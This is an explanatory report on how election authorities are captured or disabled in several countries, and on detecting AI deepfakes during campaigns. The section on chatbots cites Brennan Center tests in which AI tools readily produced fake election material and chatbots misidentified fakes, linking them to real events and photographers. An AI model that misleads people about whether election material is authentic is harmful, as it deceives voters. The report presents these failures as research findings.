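Birch and Van Ham tried to separate the effects of an election authority's formal model, de facto autonomy and capacity, using data on national elections in 156 countries between 1990 and 2012. They scored elections from 0 to 4 on how free they were of problems such as vote buying, intimidation, violence and ballot stuffing, and controlled for wealth, region and electoral system. The formal model made no significant difference. Moving from the lowest to the highest level of de facto autonomy raised the score by 1.3 points, and capacity also had a clear effect.

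James and Garnett found much the same in 480 elections held in 169 countries between 2012 and 2021. Elections were also worse run where corruption or political polarisation was high. But their measure of a well-run election included experts' views on whether officials were fair and impartial, so de facto independence was almost certain to predict it. Birch and Van Ham avoided that overlap by leaving the authority's conduct out of their measure.

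Both studies may underrate formal rules. Good appointment rules presumably work by making commissioners independent in practice. An analysis that controls for independence in practice will then show little effect from the rules, even if they caused that independence. Carolien van Ham and Holly Ann Garnett (2019) examined this link directly, using the survey of 72 countries and more detail than the three models provide, and found that formal rules do affect independence in practice. *Who runs elections and how can they be improved* (James, Loeber and colleagues, 2019) describes the relationship as weak. Elections were significantly better where the authority was independent in practice.

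The most encouraging results come from Latin America. Hartlyn and colleagues examined 104 presidential elections in 19 countries between 1980 and 2003, and classified each as acceptable, flawed or unacceptable, mainly from observers' reports. For a typical election with no governing party or sitting president in the race, they estimated the chance of an acceptable election at 48% if one party dominated the election authority, 85% if the parties on it balanced each other, and 98% if its members were independent professionals. When a sitting president won re-election, the election was flawed or unacceptable 71% of the time.

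Those three groups are based partly on how partisan the members seemed when they took office, so the figures do not test the law alone. When the researchers used their index of formal rules instead, they found that the rules had no significant effect by themselves and improved elections only where corruption was low. Van Ham and Staffan Lindberg also concluded in 2015 that the effect of the formal model depends on how established a democracy is and how well its government works. Desatova and Alexander (2022) cite such differences in context as one reason studies disagree, along with poor data and a tendency to confuse formal independence with independence in practice. On this evidence, a better appointment law helps most where politicians already obey the law and the need for it is smallest.

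An election authority's capacity may be easier to improve than its independence. In Langford and colleagues' data on 153 states from 1950 to 2019, democracies whose authorities had the lowest capacity had an estimated 70% chance of widespread concern about an election's fairness, compared with 42% for those with average capacity. Writing independent oversight into the constitution made no clear difference. The researchers warn that cause and effect could run the other way, since stable democracies may build better commissions.

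Other institutions can partly make up for a weak election authority. Birch and Van Ham found that independent courts, free media and active civil society groups improved elections most where the authority had little autonomy. Courts had to be fully independent to make a difference, while even partly free media helped. If an authority ignored the government's deepfakes, journalists could still expose them.

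### Deadlock and capture in a simple vote

A balanced commission's voting rule can matter as much as its membership. Suppose one party accuses another of publishing a deepfake, and the commission votes on whether to act. Members from the accuser's side always vote to act. Each member from the accused party does so with probability 0.1, independently of the others.

The US Federal Election Commission normally has three members from each main party and needs four votes to act. On a commission like this, the accusing party needs at least one vote from the accused party's members. If each of those three members independently has a 0.9 chance of refusing, the chance that all three refuse is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, so the commission acts with a probability of about 0.27.

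A commission could instead have two members from each party and a neutral member who is equally likely to vote either way, with three votes needed to act. The accuser's side then needs one more vote from the other three members. The probability that all three refuse is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.405, so the commission acts with probability of about 0.60.

A commission with four members from one party and two from the other, again needing four votes, always acts against the minority party. It acts against the majority party only if at least two of that party's four members vote against their own party, which happens with probability 0.05.

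| Commission | Votes needed | Chance of acting against party A | Chance of acting against party B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 from A, 3 from B | 4 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 2 from A, 2 from B, 1 neutral | 3 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 4 from A, 2 from B | 4 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 2 from A, 2 from B, 1 "neutral" who secretly sides with A | 3 | 0.27 | 1 |

The 3–3 commission treats the parties equally but usually does nothing, so both parties' fakes tend to stay online. The 4–2 commission can act easily, but does so almost only against the minority party. Lowering the 3–3 commission's threshold to three votes would end the deadlock, but either party could then have the other's videos removed whenever it liked.

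When a commission has the power to remove political content, deadlock seems less dangerous than control by one party. Companies, courts and journalists can still respond to a fake if the commission does not, but a minority party has little defence against a majority that can always outvote it. A commission could reasonably issue a public correction with fewer votes, because a correction doesn't remove any content.

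Adding a neutral member looks like the best compromise, and Joseph recommends an odd number of members to prevent deadlock. But every close decision then depends on one person, whom each party will want to choose. A supposedly neutral member who secretly favours one side makes the commission almost as lopsided as the 4–2 one (see the last row of the table). Little evidence exists on how such commissions perform. Only about 6% of the elections Hartlyn and colleagues studied had an authority that combined party nominees with independents, and these elections did no better than those under one-party control.

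The example ignores whether the accusation is true, and a commission that acts 60% of the time is no use if it acts in the wrong cases. If the neutral member could always tell a fake from a genuine video, the commission would act on every fake, and would act on a false accusation with a probability of only 0.19. Good forensic advice to that member would therefore help more than any change in the voting rule.

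The example also assumes that members decide separately. If the accused party's three members always vote together, the 3–3 commission acts with probability 0.1 instead of 0.27. Real commissioners also bargain, so two parties might agree to overlook each other's fakes or join forces against a newcomer with no seat on the commission, a risk that Hartlyn and colleagues raise for party-balanced authorities. If a seat is vacant and the commission still needs four votes, they are harder to get from five members than from six. The example also leaves out deadlines. A commission that takes a week to find its fourth vote cannot act in time on a video posted two days before the election.

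## How election authorities are captured or disabled

A government can usually make an election authority compliant without abolishing it, by choosing its members, cutting its budget, setting its priorities or leaving seats empty, often without breaking any law. Each of these steps also has an innocent explanation, which makes capture (control of a supervisor by a party, government or company it is meant to supervise) hard to prove. The best-documented disputes concern voter rolls, polling stations and campaign money, and few involve AI. But any new powers over AI would go to the same commissions, with their existing weaknesses.

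### Choosing the members in India

The Election Commission of India, which already tells parties to take down deepfakes during campaigns, has a chief commissioner and two other commissioners. The constitution lets parliament decide how to choose them, but for seven decades parliament passed no law on the subject and governments chose them alone. In March 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that a committee of the prime minister, the leader of the opposition and the chief justice should select the commissioners until parliament passed a law.

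That December, Parliament passed a law that replaced the chief justice on the selection committee with a cabinet minister nominated by the prime minister, so the government now has two of the three votes. The Supreme Court judge Dipankar Datta (2026), in *Dr. Jaya Thakur vs Union Of India*, quotes other clauses that give the government more control over appointments. The law minister heads the search committee that lists five candidates, and the selection committee may choose someone who is not on the list. A vacancy on the selection committee does not invalidate an appointment, so the government could fill a post while the opposition's seat was empty.

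The government has a reasonable defence. The court had described its own committee as a stopgap, and the constitution gives the decision to parliament. In a 2024 affidavit the government also argued that a commission's independence does not depend on having a judge on the selection panel. T. N. Seshan's record supports this to some extent. A government appointed him without consulting anybody, and he became famous in the 1990s for enforcing campaign rules against every party.

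Datta was unpersuaded because a minister cannot be expected to defy the prime minister who nominated him, according to Choudhury's *Supreme Court constitutes 5-judge Constitution Bench*. He thought the law might survive a challenge based only on the chief justice's exclusion, but that it also had to pass a "perception test", as The New Indian Express' *PM-picked minister can't defy him* (2026) reported. This view was preliminary. The government had asked for a larger bench after the petitioners finished their arguments, and on 23 September 2026 the two judges hearing the case split over that request. Five judges will now hear the case on 19 January 2027, according to The New Indian Express' *Five-judge SC bench to hear challenge to 2023 law* (2026). By then the law will have been in force for three years, and all three sitting commissioners were appointed under it.

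The Indian Express found that two of those commissioners, Sukhbir Singh Sandhu and Vivek Joshi, objected on record at least 14 times in ten months to decisions that they said had gone out without their knowledge. According to The Hitavada's *Oppn to seek motion in Parlt for CEC’s removal* (2026), the objections concerned a nationwide revision of the voter rolls, including a change to the registration form, the handling of additions and deletions, and central control of the voter database. The commission replied that differing views are normal in any institution and that all its orders had full legal sanction.

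The commission decides by majority, so two members who agree can outvote the chief. That safeguard fails if orders go out before the other two have seen them. *Parliament for CEC, the CEC for ECs* (Hindustan Times, 2026) explains that the chief commissioner, Gyanesh Kumar, has the same protection from removal as a Supreme Court judge, whereas the president can remove either of the others on the chief's recommendation. The chief can therefore start the dismissal of a commissioner who complains about him.

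Parliament's presiding officers rejected the opposition parties' first notice to remove Kumar. A second, from 73 MPs, was still pending when the parties began drafting a third in September. In October the speaker of the lower house said he would examine any new motion under the usual rules, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Fresh Motion To Remove CEC Will Follow Rules* (2026). That month about 240 opposition MPs marched on the commission's offices to demand a meeting and Kumar's resignation. Singh's *A ‘one-man’ Election Commission?* also gives the commission's account that by 4pm no party had asked for an appointment, and that the MPs refused its offer to send a senior official to collect their memorandum.

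None of this proves that the government directs the commission. The written objections are good evidence that one member made decisions that all three should have made together, which is a serious fault even if he acted for his own reasons. They also complicate the case against the 2023 law, because Sandhu and Joshi were appointed through the same government-controlled process and still objected in writing.

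### Cutting money and staff in Mexico

Mexico's National Electoral Institute is harder to fill with loyalists. Its eleven councillors serve staggered nine-year terms, and appointing them normally requires a two-thirds vote in the lower house. President Andrés Manuel López Obrador, who blamed the institute's predecessor for his defeat in 2006, tried to cut its budget and staff.

In late 2021, President López Obrador's allies in Mexico's lower house cut almost 5 billion pesos from the National Electoral Institute's 2022 budget request, shortly before the institute had to run a recall referendum that he wanted. The institute said it could not afford the vote and suspended preparations, but the Supreme Court told it to go ahead with the money it had. The law required as many polling stations as in a federal election, more than 160,000, but the institute opened about 57,000. López Obrador blamed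 the institute for the shortfall, which his coalition's budget cut had helped to cause.

Mexico's president, Andrés Manuel López Obrador, tried to restructure the National Electoral Institute, which runs the country's elections. His constitutional amendment failed in December 2022 because his coalition lacked two-thirds of the votes, so the coalition passed ordinary laws known as Plan B. The institute calculated that these would abolish about 85% of the posts in its career service, mostly in the district offices that train poll workers and set up polling stations. In 2023 the Supreme Court struck down both parts of the plan by nine votes to two. The justices objected to how legislators had rushed the bills through, and did not rule on whether an election authority can lose most of its staff.

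López Obrador defended Plan B as austerity. He called the institute one of the most expensive election authorities in the world, and some of its councillors had gone to court to keep salaries higher than his. A legislature may reasonably ask whether elections could cost less, but a government seeking savings would normally first find out which posts the institute could spare. Plan B came with no convincing study of which posts those were. It also followed years of attacks on the institute's leadership and a failed attempt to replace it.

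Later events weakened the court's protection of the institute's budget, which could last only while the court itself was protected. A 2024 reform made judges stand for election, and none of the nine justices who had voted against Plan B won a seat on the new Supreme Court in June 2025. Congress gave the institute roughly half of what it had requested to run that election, and the institute opened about 84,000 polling stations, half as many as in 2024.

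### Setting priorities in the UK

British ministers gained a gentler form of influence over the Electoral Commission. The Elections Act 2022 lets them write a strategy and policy statement that sets out the government's priorities for elections. Once parliament approves the statement, the commission must "have regard to" it, so it has to consider the priorities but can depart from them for good reason. The commission must also report on its response, and a committee of MPs can examine its record.

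While the bill was before parliament, all but one of the commissioners signed a letter asking ministers to drop the plan. They argued that a government should not guide the work of the body that oversees its own elections. Ministers replied that they issue similar statements to Ofcom and the energy regulator, and that the new statement would not let them decide individual cases. The comparison is weak because the energy regulator's rulings do not affect whether ministers keep their jobs.

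Parliament approved the first statement in early 2024, months before a general election. It has no expiry date, so when the Conservatives lost, Labour ministers inherited it and the power to rewrite it. Withdrawing it would not fix the underlying problem, because a later government could issue a new one under the same Act.

Nobody has shown that the commission opened or dropped a case because of the statement. Such influence would be hard to detect, since it would affect which problems staff look for and which they leave until later. The same Act had a more definite effect on enforcement by barring the commission from bringing criminal prosecutions, a power it had never used but had planned to develop. Ministers said that prosecution was a job for the police and public prosecutors.

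### Split votes and empty seats in the US

The Federal Election Commission, which enforces American campaign finance law, can fail without anybody capturing it, because its seats are normally split 3–3 between the parties and it needs four votes to act. Ann Ravel, a Democratic commissioner who favoured stricter enforcement, calculated that the commission deadlocked on 2.9% of substantive votes in enforcement cases closed in 2006 and on 30% in those closed in 2016. Republican commissioners have argued that the split votes show the system working as Congress intended, because they stop the party in power from punishing its opponents.

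In 2023, the advocacy group Public Citizen asked the Federal Election Commission to clarify that a law against fraudulent misrepresentation covers deceptive deepfakes. The commissioners split 3–3 on whether to ask for public comments. After a second petition they agreed to ask, and thousands of people replied. In September 2024, weeks before the presidential election, the commission decided not to write a rule and instead published an interpretation that the existing law applies whatever technology a campaign uses.

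Members of both parties supported that decision, a compromise often cited as an example of deadlock. Sean Cooksey, the Republican chair, had argued that Congress had given the commission no power to regulate AI in general. He had a point, because the law is narrow and mainly stops candidates and their agents from falsely claiming to speak for an opponent. It may not cover a deepfake made by an independent group, and the commission could not change that by reinterpreting the law.

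The commission then lost its quorum. Cooksey and another Republican left in early 2025, and President Trump removed the Democratic chair, Ellen Weintraub, who called her removal unlawful. From 1 May the commission had three members, one fewer than the four it needs, and a third Republican left in October. Without a quorum it cannot open an investigation, fine anyone, write a rule or advise a campaign on whether a planned advert is legal. Its staff can still publish campaign finance reports.

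The Federal Election Commission (FEC) lacked a quorum throughout the 2026 midterm campaign. Former Republican commissioners urged the Senate to act, warning that Democrats could otherwise thwart Trump's nominees "indefinitely" (Greenwood, *Former Republican FEC Officials Push Senate to Confirm Trump's Nominees*, 2026). On 1 December, a Senate committee advanced two of the nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, on a party-line vote (Greenwood, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*, 2026). The full Senate was due to vote on 7 December on a package of more than 100 nominees that included both (Greenwood, *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, 2026). Before that vote, the campaign group Issue One published a statement headed *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months*.

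Calling the commission "back in business" may be optimistic. Stow and Woodson are Republicans, and if both were confirmed, the commission would have four members, two from each party, so every decision would need all four votes. In the earlier voting example, a full commission of six acted on 27% of accusations. A commission of four would act on 1%, because both members from the accused party would have to agree, and each has a 0.1 chance of doing so.

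A president or Senate can disable the commission without announcing it by leaving seats empty, and each can blame the other. The commission had already lacked a quorum for part of 2008 and for most of the period from September 2019 to December 2020, so this weakness was well known before 2025. Members can already stay until they are replaced. Congress could also bar them from leaving before then, but that rule would be hard to enforce against someone who resigns.

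### Outright control in Venezuela

The evidence about how Hungary's election commission has behaved is mixed, although the country is the usual European example of party control. OSCE observers called the 2022 election well administered and mainly criticized the governing party's advantages in media and public money.

Venezuela's constitution makes the National Electoral Council a separate branch of the state, but the legislature appoints its five members. In 2023 a legislature controlled by the governing party chose a council led by Elvis Amoroso, who, as the state's chief auditor, had barred leading opposition politicians from office. After the July 2024 presidential election, the council declared that Nicolás Maduro had won with about 51% of the vote, but it never published results by polling station.

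Venezuelan voting machines print a tally sheet when the polls close, and party witnesses are entitled to a copy. The opposition collected and published sheets from more than 80% of the machines, which showed its candidate, Edmundo González, with about 67% of the vote. The Carter Center, an American organisation that had observed the vote at the electoral council's invitation, concluded that the election could not be considered democratic. A panel of UN experts found no precedent in modern democratic elections for announcing a winner without detailed results.

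The council blamed a cyberattack, and the country's highest court, which the government also controlled, certified Maduro's victory. An attack might have delayed publication, but it could not explain why the council still had not released the figures months later, since it should have had its own copies of the tally sheets.

### Independence without oversight in South Korea

South Korea's National Election Commission has strong constitutional protections. The president, parliament and the chief justice each choose three of its nine members. A member can lose office only through impeachment or a prison sentence. The need for such protections was clear in December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the commission's offices, citing unproven suspicions of fraud.

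Two months later, the Constitutional Court ruled that the state auditor had no authority to inspect the commission. On the same day, the auditor published its earlier finding of 878 breaches of hiring rules at the commission over about ten years, some of which favoured senior officials' children. The auditor answers to the president, so the court was protecting the commission from the executive. But the ruling also left a large public employer that had a record of favouritism without regular outside audits.

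The commission's failures became much more visible in the local elections of 3 June 2026. Staff had to send extra ballot papers to 67 of 14,288 polling stations, about 0.5%, according to *Election commission faces probe, major overhaul* (Jung, 2026). An unknown number of voters could not vote. The commission's chair offered to resign, and police estimated that a protest outside a counting centre in Seoul reached more than 30,000 people. The commission gave six outsiders until 19 June to establish the cause of the shortages, according to *Election watchdog launches fact-finding team to look into ballot shortages* (The Korea Times, 2026).

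Investigators later found that staff at 30 local commissions had entered false turnout figures during voting. A special counsel, an independent prosecutor who began work in September, identified 25 of the cases from turnout records and interviews with about 70 officials, and a joint team of police and prosecutors identified the other five. Yoon (2026), in *Data manipulation found at 30 election commissions*, reports that staff had changed overall totals to match hourly figures entered by mistake.

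*1 election official arrested in alleged vote count manipulation case* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that officials later corrected the final turnout figures, so the investigators' findings on turnout describe officials hiding errors and do not show that anyone changed who won. The counsel also accuses some officials of tampering with records of the vote count, which would be more serious. On 24 November a court in Seoul allowed the arrest of one regional official, accused of concealing and forging a count sheet, because the suspect might destroy evidence, but it refused warrants for seven others. The court has convicted nobody, and refusing to detain the seven does not clear them.

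Other claims have much weaker evidence. In Incheon's mayoral race, the two main candidates received exactly 3,030 and 1,440 votes in each of two neighbouring areas, which the losing side called "statistically almost impossible". The local commission said that separate teams had handled the two areas and that the match was a coincidence. Such a match is very unlikely between any two areas picked in advance, but people searching for oddities can compare every pair of areas. A city with 150 areas has 11,175 pairs, and the whole country has far more. A recount of the paper ballots in the two areas would be better evidence than either side's intuition.

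The lawmaker Han Dong-hoon has proposed replacing the commission's part-time chair, a Supreme Court justice, with a full-time one, and letting the state auditor inspect the commission. A full-time chair is easy to support, but the inspections would give a future president like Yoon lawful access to the commission's files. An auditor whom parliament appoints by a large majority, with access to the commission's records but no power over its decisions, would be less risky.

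### How to recognise capture

Mistakes that mostly help one party suggest that election officials are captured rather than incompetent, because incompetence should hurt every party. If ten disputed decisions were independent and each was equally likely to help the government or the opposition, at least nine would help the government only about 1% of the time (11 in 1,024). Such a pattern deserves an explanation, although real decisions are rarely independent and the result depends on which ones are counted.

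Either sabotage of the conservative opposition or higher conservative turnout than officials expected could explain where South Korea's ballots ran out. Of the 67 polling stations affected, 15 were in Songpa, a conservative stronghold in Seoul, and another 26 were in the traditionally conservative south-east. Because this pattern alone could mislead, investigators need to know how many ballots each station received and whether staff applied the same allocation standard everywhere. The police began to examine that standard within days.

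Records of this kind are stronger evidence than accusations, especially when they predate the dispute. The Venezuelan sheets came from the council's own machines on election night. Sandhu and Joshi wrote their objections months before the press reported them, and had nothing obvious to gain. A defeated candidate who offers only a suspicious pattern has much weaker evidence, even if the suspicion turns out to be right.

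An authority's response to a challenge also helps show whether its officials are honest. Honest officials who have made a mistake may be slow or embarrassed, but they can usually release the underlying figures and let outsiders check them. Venezuela's council withheld the only figures that could have vindicated it. South Korea's commission invited outside investigators, and the special counsel got access to its turnout logs, which is why the public knows about the false entries. But those entries were a cover-up, and officials who habitually hide small errors are harder to believe when they deny large ones.

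The rules can also show a risk of capture before anyone abuses them. India's selection law gives the government control of appointments whether or not the present commissioners are fair, and a less scrupulous British government than those so far could abuse the statement power. Critics should be able to object to such rules without proving that a particular election was stolen.

### If these bodies could police speech

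A biased decision about online speech leaves fewer traces than one about polling stations, which can cause queues, complaints and missing ballots. If a government controlled appointments to a commission that could remove deepfakes, the commission could favour the government even if every removal was correct. It could act within an hour on fakes of ministers and take a week over fakes of their opponents. Only someone who could see the delayed complaints would notice the difference. In India, a chief commissioner who issued orders without telling colleagues could have an opposition video taken down before the other commissioners could object.

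Budget cuts would hurt monitoring most. A commission that cannot pay analysts has to rely on complaints, and large parties have the lawyers and volunteers to file them. Small parties and ordinary voters would get less protection, even if officials treated every complaint equally.

Government priorities could have a similar effect with less publicity. Ministers might ask a commission to concentrate on foreign interference, which is a legitimate concern, and domestic campaigns using deepfakes would then face less scrutiny. A party harmed by this would struggle to challenge it in court, because there would be no decision against the party to appeal.

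An empty or deadlocked commission gives reckless campaigns an advantage over cautious ones, even though it censors nobody. A cautious campaign that cannot get advice on a planned AI advert may drop it, while a reckless one runs its advert and faces no penalty until long after the vote, if ever.

Full control of an election authority would be the most dangerous form of capture, because a ruling party could use rules against fakes to suppress the truth. Venezuelan officials called the opposition's tally sheets forgeries, and prosecutors opened an investigation into the website that published them. If the electoral council had held the power to remove synthetic content, it could have ordered every platform to delete the sheets as AI fabrications, a claim few voters could have checked themselves.

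South Korea's commission already helps enforce a ban on election deepfakes, so insulation without oversight is a real risk there. Voters notice at once when a polling station has no ballot paper for them, but they seldom know when officials have wrongly removed a video. If nobody outside the commission can inspect its orders, its staff could hide that mistake as easily as they hid a wrong turnout figure.

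## Finding AI manipulation during a campaign

Somebody has to find a fake before anyone can correct it, remove it or punish its maker. In spring 2026 the UK's Electoral Commission tried to find fakes itself, using software that searched social media for deepfakes around the May elections. Figures since given by its chief executive, Vijay Rangarajan, suggest that the software saved a great deal of work, but they don't show how many fakes it missed.

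### The British pilot

The pilot ran from April to June and covered England, Scotland and Wales, which all had elections on 7 May. According to the Electoral Commission, the system looked for deepfake audio and video that misled voters about the electoral process or falsely depicted candidates. The commission worked with the Accelerated Capability Environment, an innovation unit inside the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing.

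The software analysed about three million posts and flagged 147 items, or about one in 20,000. *Fighting the Fakes* (Eichler, 2026) reports that the software gave content a confidence score, and that a human analyst reviewed every potential deepfake before the commission made any decision. Staff judged ten of the flagged items "really quite misleading" and referred them to social media companies or the police. According to Ball, Rangarajan said that these posts had not had much effect.

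People could not have done this unaided, because reading three million posts at ten seconds each would take more than 8,000 hours. But the 147 flags averaged fewer than two a day over three months.

A commission has to finish collection, scoring and human review within Rangarajan's three-hour limit for warning candidates, so one whose analysts work office hours would miss the deadline for most fakes posted in the evening. To save time, staff warn the candidate without first trying to identify who made the fake, an approach Rangarajan calls "perpetrator neutral".

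A candidate who is warned about a fake has to decide whether to deny it publicly. A denial helps if many people have seen the fake, but it can draw attention to one that hardly anyone has noticed. The warning is therefore more useful if it includes an estimate of how far the fake has spread.

Referral is the weakest step. Sarah Mackie, the commission's head in Scotland, says in *Software tackling deepfakes to be piloted for Scottish and Welsh elections* that the commission cannot demand removal but wants the power to do so. The police can act only if someone may have broken the law. When the Conservative MP George Freeman reported a fake video claiming that he was defecting to Reform UK, the Metropolitan Police said it did not meet the legal test for a crime, according to Mortimer (2026), in *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians*.

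The Home Office unit gave the commission technical help that few election authorities could afford alone. But the Home Office answers to a minister, and whoever sets the software's threshold or its list of names influences which fakes the analysts see. Nobody has suggested that ministers interfered with the pilot. The commission could guard against interference by controlling those settings itself and publishing the number of flags and referrals for each party after the vote.

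### What the software missed

Analysts reviewed only the items the software flagged, so nobody can tell whether the ten referrals were all of the harmful fakes or ten out of a thousand.

They could check a random sample of the posts the software didn't flag, but fakes are so rare that the sample would have to be enormous. If the software had missed ten fakes, a random sample of 750,000 posts, a quarter of the total, would still have about a 6% chance of containing none of them. Planting known fakes and counting how many the software flags would take less work, but it would only measure how well the software catches fakes of that kind.

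Another way to estimate the share of deepfakes the software caught is to compare the commission's list with one that someone else compiled separately. If fact-checkers had found 20 deepfakes and the software had flagged five of those, it probably caught about a quarter of all the fakes. This estimate would be too high if both searches tended to find the same popular posts. Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, could be a partner for such a comparison. *From AI videos to dodgy bar charts* describes how the charity used its own AI tools during the same elections to monitor candidates' claims on social media, although it was looking for false claims of every kind. During the 2024 general election campaign, Full Fact used software to analyse 142,909 articles, transcripts and posts, spent more than 450 hours on monitoring, and produced about 217 verdicts.

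Surveys of voters give a very different impression from the pilot. Cooke (2026) reports a poll in which 16% of people said they had come across political deepfakes more than five times around the May vote. This does not prove that the software missed many deepfakes, because millions of people can see the same video, and some respondents probably counted obvious satire or mistook real footage for a fake. The pilot would also have ignored many deepfakes that voters remember because its remit was narrow.

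### False alarms on a national scale

A small error rate becomes a serious problem when almost every post is innocent. Suppose a national system checks 100 million posts during a general election, of which 1,000 are harmful deepfakes, and it catches 900 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the innocent posts, it raises about a million false alarms, and fewer than one in a thousand flagged posts is a harmful deepfake.

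| Innocent posts wrongly flagged | False alarms | Fakes caught | Fakes as a share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000,000 | 900 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 900 | 0.9% |
| 0.005% | 5,000 | 900 | 15% |

At two minutes per flag, analysts would need more than 33,000 hours to review the flags in the first row, but only about 200 hours for those in the last. The pilot's result was close to the last row. If all 137 flags that staff did not refer were false alarms, the software wrongly flagged about 0.0046% of posts. The true rate may be lower, because some of the 137 may have been real deepfakes that were unlikely to mislead anyone.

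That rate is encouraging, but the commission may have missed more fakes to achieve it, because a stricter threshold reduces false alarms but also lets more fakes through. The table keeps the number of fakes caught at 900 for simplicity, but with a real detector it would probably fall from one row to the next.

Human reviewers have to catch the remaining errors. If the commission wrongly called a genuine recording a deepfake, it would itself mislead voters, and a candidate recorded saying something shameful could cite the commission's finding to deny having said it.

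### Telling whether AI made a clip

Mackie acknowledges that the software's results are not always certain, and British ministers cited the lack of a reliable test as a reason for refusing to ban deepfakes of politicians. A voter or local journalist without forensic software may ask a chatbot instead.

Asking a chatbot whether election material is authentic is a bad idea, according to tests that the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University's law school, ran between February and August 2026. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how the researchers first used AI tools to make false election material, including a fake federal memo about ineligible voters and a picture of someone stuffing ballots into a drop box. Every tool they tested produced convincing fakes. They then asked chatbots whether the material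 was authentic, and most got it wrong, even about images they had generated themselves.

Lawrence Norden, a co-author of the study, told Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that chatbots had linked fake images to real events and credited real people as the photographers. The study also found that chatbots consistently rejected false written claims about elections, so people who have learned to trust a chatbot on written claims may trust it on pictures too. The study tested general-purpose chatbots, and the result does not measure how well specialist software or a trained analyst would do.

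A more dependable approach is for AI tools to mark content when they create it. Some tools attach metadata, a record of where the file came from. Others add a watermark, a visible or hidden pattern in the image or sound itself. Metadata often disappears when someone takes a screenshot, and people can crop out a visible watermark. A hidden watermark usually survives better, but heavy editing can destroy it.

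A valid mark is good evidence that a particular company's tool made or edited a file. A missing mark proves very little, because someone may have removed it or used a tool that never adds one. A mark also doesn't show that the content is misleading, since a campaign might use AI to remove background noise from a genuine speech. Someone could also run an embarrassing but genuine photograph through an AI editor to add a mark, then claim the photograph is fake.

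Since August 2026, California has required companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users to add such information and offer detection tools. EU rules that took effect on the same day have similar aims. California's duties apply to images, video and audio, as TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* explains, so they do not cover AI-written posts. Norden adds that a company's marks do not have to be readable by anyone else's tools, so an analyst with a clip of unknown origin may have to try one company's detector after another.

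Many of those detectors don't exist yet. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* describes an audit of 13 companies, done with the human rights group WITNESS soon after the laws took effect. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Of the other six, only one had a detector that identified every test image made with the company's own AI tool.

When the Brennan Center repeated its tests under the new law, chatbots still did badly at spotting AI images. Norden says Google's Gemini was the exception, because it read the metadata and told users what the metadata could and could not establish. But by October, according to Ahmed, Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on the images it generated, so people were less likely to recognise one in a feed without checking.

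### Who else can see

Rangarajan would rather leave large-scale monitoring to a national system that his commission and others could use. A commission that searches for fakes needs the skill to find them, and it also has to make judgements about them every day. Jeff Pope, Australia's electoral commissioner, told a parliamentary committee that the more judgements his commission has to make, the more people may challenge its impartiality, according to AAP's *‘Biting heads off puppies’* (2026).

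Social media companies know where people log in, which accounts appear to share a device, and how many users saw a post before its author deleted it. These data can expose a covert network even if its posts contain only genuine pictures and true statements. Outsiders' legal rights to such data vary, but some clues are public. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) describes an invented American freelance writer, Ervin B. Hoskins. Instagram's public account information listed his account's location as Iran, and X's showed that his account connected through a West Asian version of its Android app.

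Hoskins was one of seven fake journalists in an Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed on 8 October 2026. The operatives had used ChatGPT to help them pitch and polish articles, and placed almost 100 in about a dozen outlets. AI companies can see requests like these before anything is published, while social media companies cannot. Even so, the first article that OpenAI identified appeared in July 2025 and the last in October 2026, so the operation had been publishing for about 15 months when the public learned of it, far longer than most election campaigns last.

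The same report covered a Russian operation aimed at Latin America. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write progress reports for their superiors, and only a minority of their work involved making fake material. They ran a think tank whose local employees wrote most of its original content, apparently without knowing who they were working for. A deepfake detector would have had little to flag, but OpenAI found the operation because the Russians had described it to ChatGPT.

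Those descriptions were unreliable because the operatives took credit for events they had not caused, so OpenAI had to compare their claims with what had happened. It concluded that stories placed in established media had reached more people than fake social media accounts had. After the Iranian operation was exposed, the Middle East Monitor, which had published at least 21 of its articles, removed the fake authors' pages, but posts by one of those authors stayed up in the community section of the American site Daily Kos.

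Each AI company sees only how its own products are used. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operatives seldom stay on one platform and sometimes use several AI models. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian group that appeared to make videos with other companies' AI tools and post them on YouTube. If a group runs a downloaded model on its own computers, no company sees its requests. Companies also choose which operations to publicise, so their reports are good evidence that an operation existed but don't reliably show how many there are.

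Security agencies can draw on intercepted communications and informants, so they are better placed to identify a foreign government behind a network. In September 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a National Centre for Information Defence to find and disrupt disinformation by hostile states. *Burnham announces plan for new UK center to fight disinformation* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, is leading the initial work. The centre will also target AI-driven fakes, according to *UK gears up for fight against Russia’s disinformation machine* (Markovic, 2026).

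Such a centre could supply the national monitoring that Rangarajan wants, but it would answer to a government that competes in elections. It should pass evidence of foreign interference to the Electoral Commission and leave decisions about domestic campaigners to others. An election authority that depends on the government for intelligence can also lose that intelligence. Norden says the US federal government has withdrawn from arrangements for sharing information about threats with election officials. Many officials would now refuse its help, partly because the people they trusted have gone.

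Independent researchers have no access to secret intelligence, but they can publish what they find and do not answer to the government. The Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026) reports that researchers monitoring the October 2025 Dutch election found relatively little AI content, but that some deepfake posts drew 23 times as much engagement as ordinary political content. A monitoring system should therefore rank flagged posts by how fast they are spreading as well as how likely they are to be fake.

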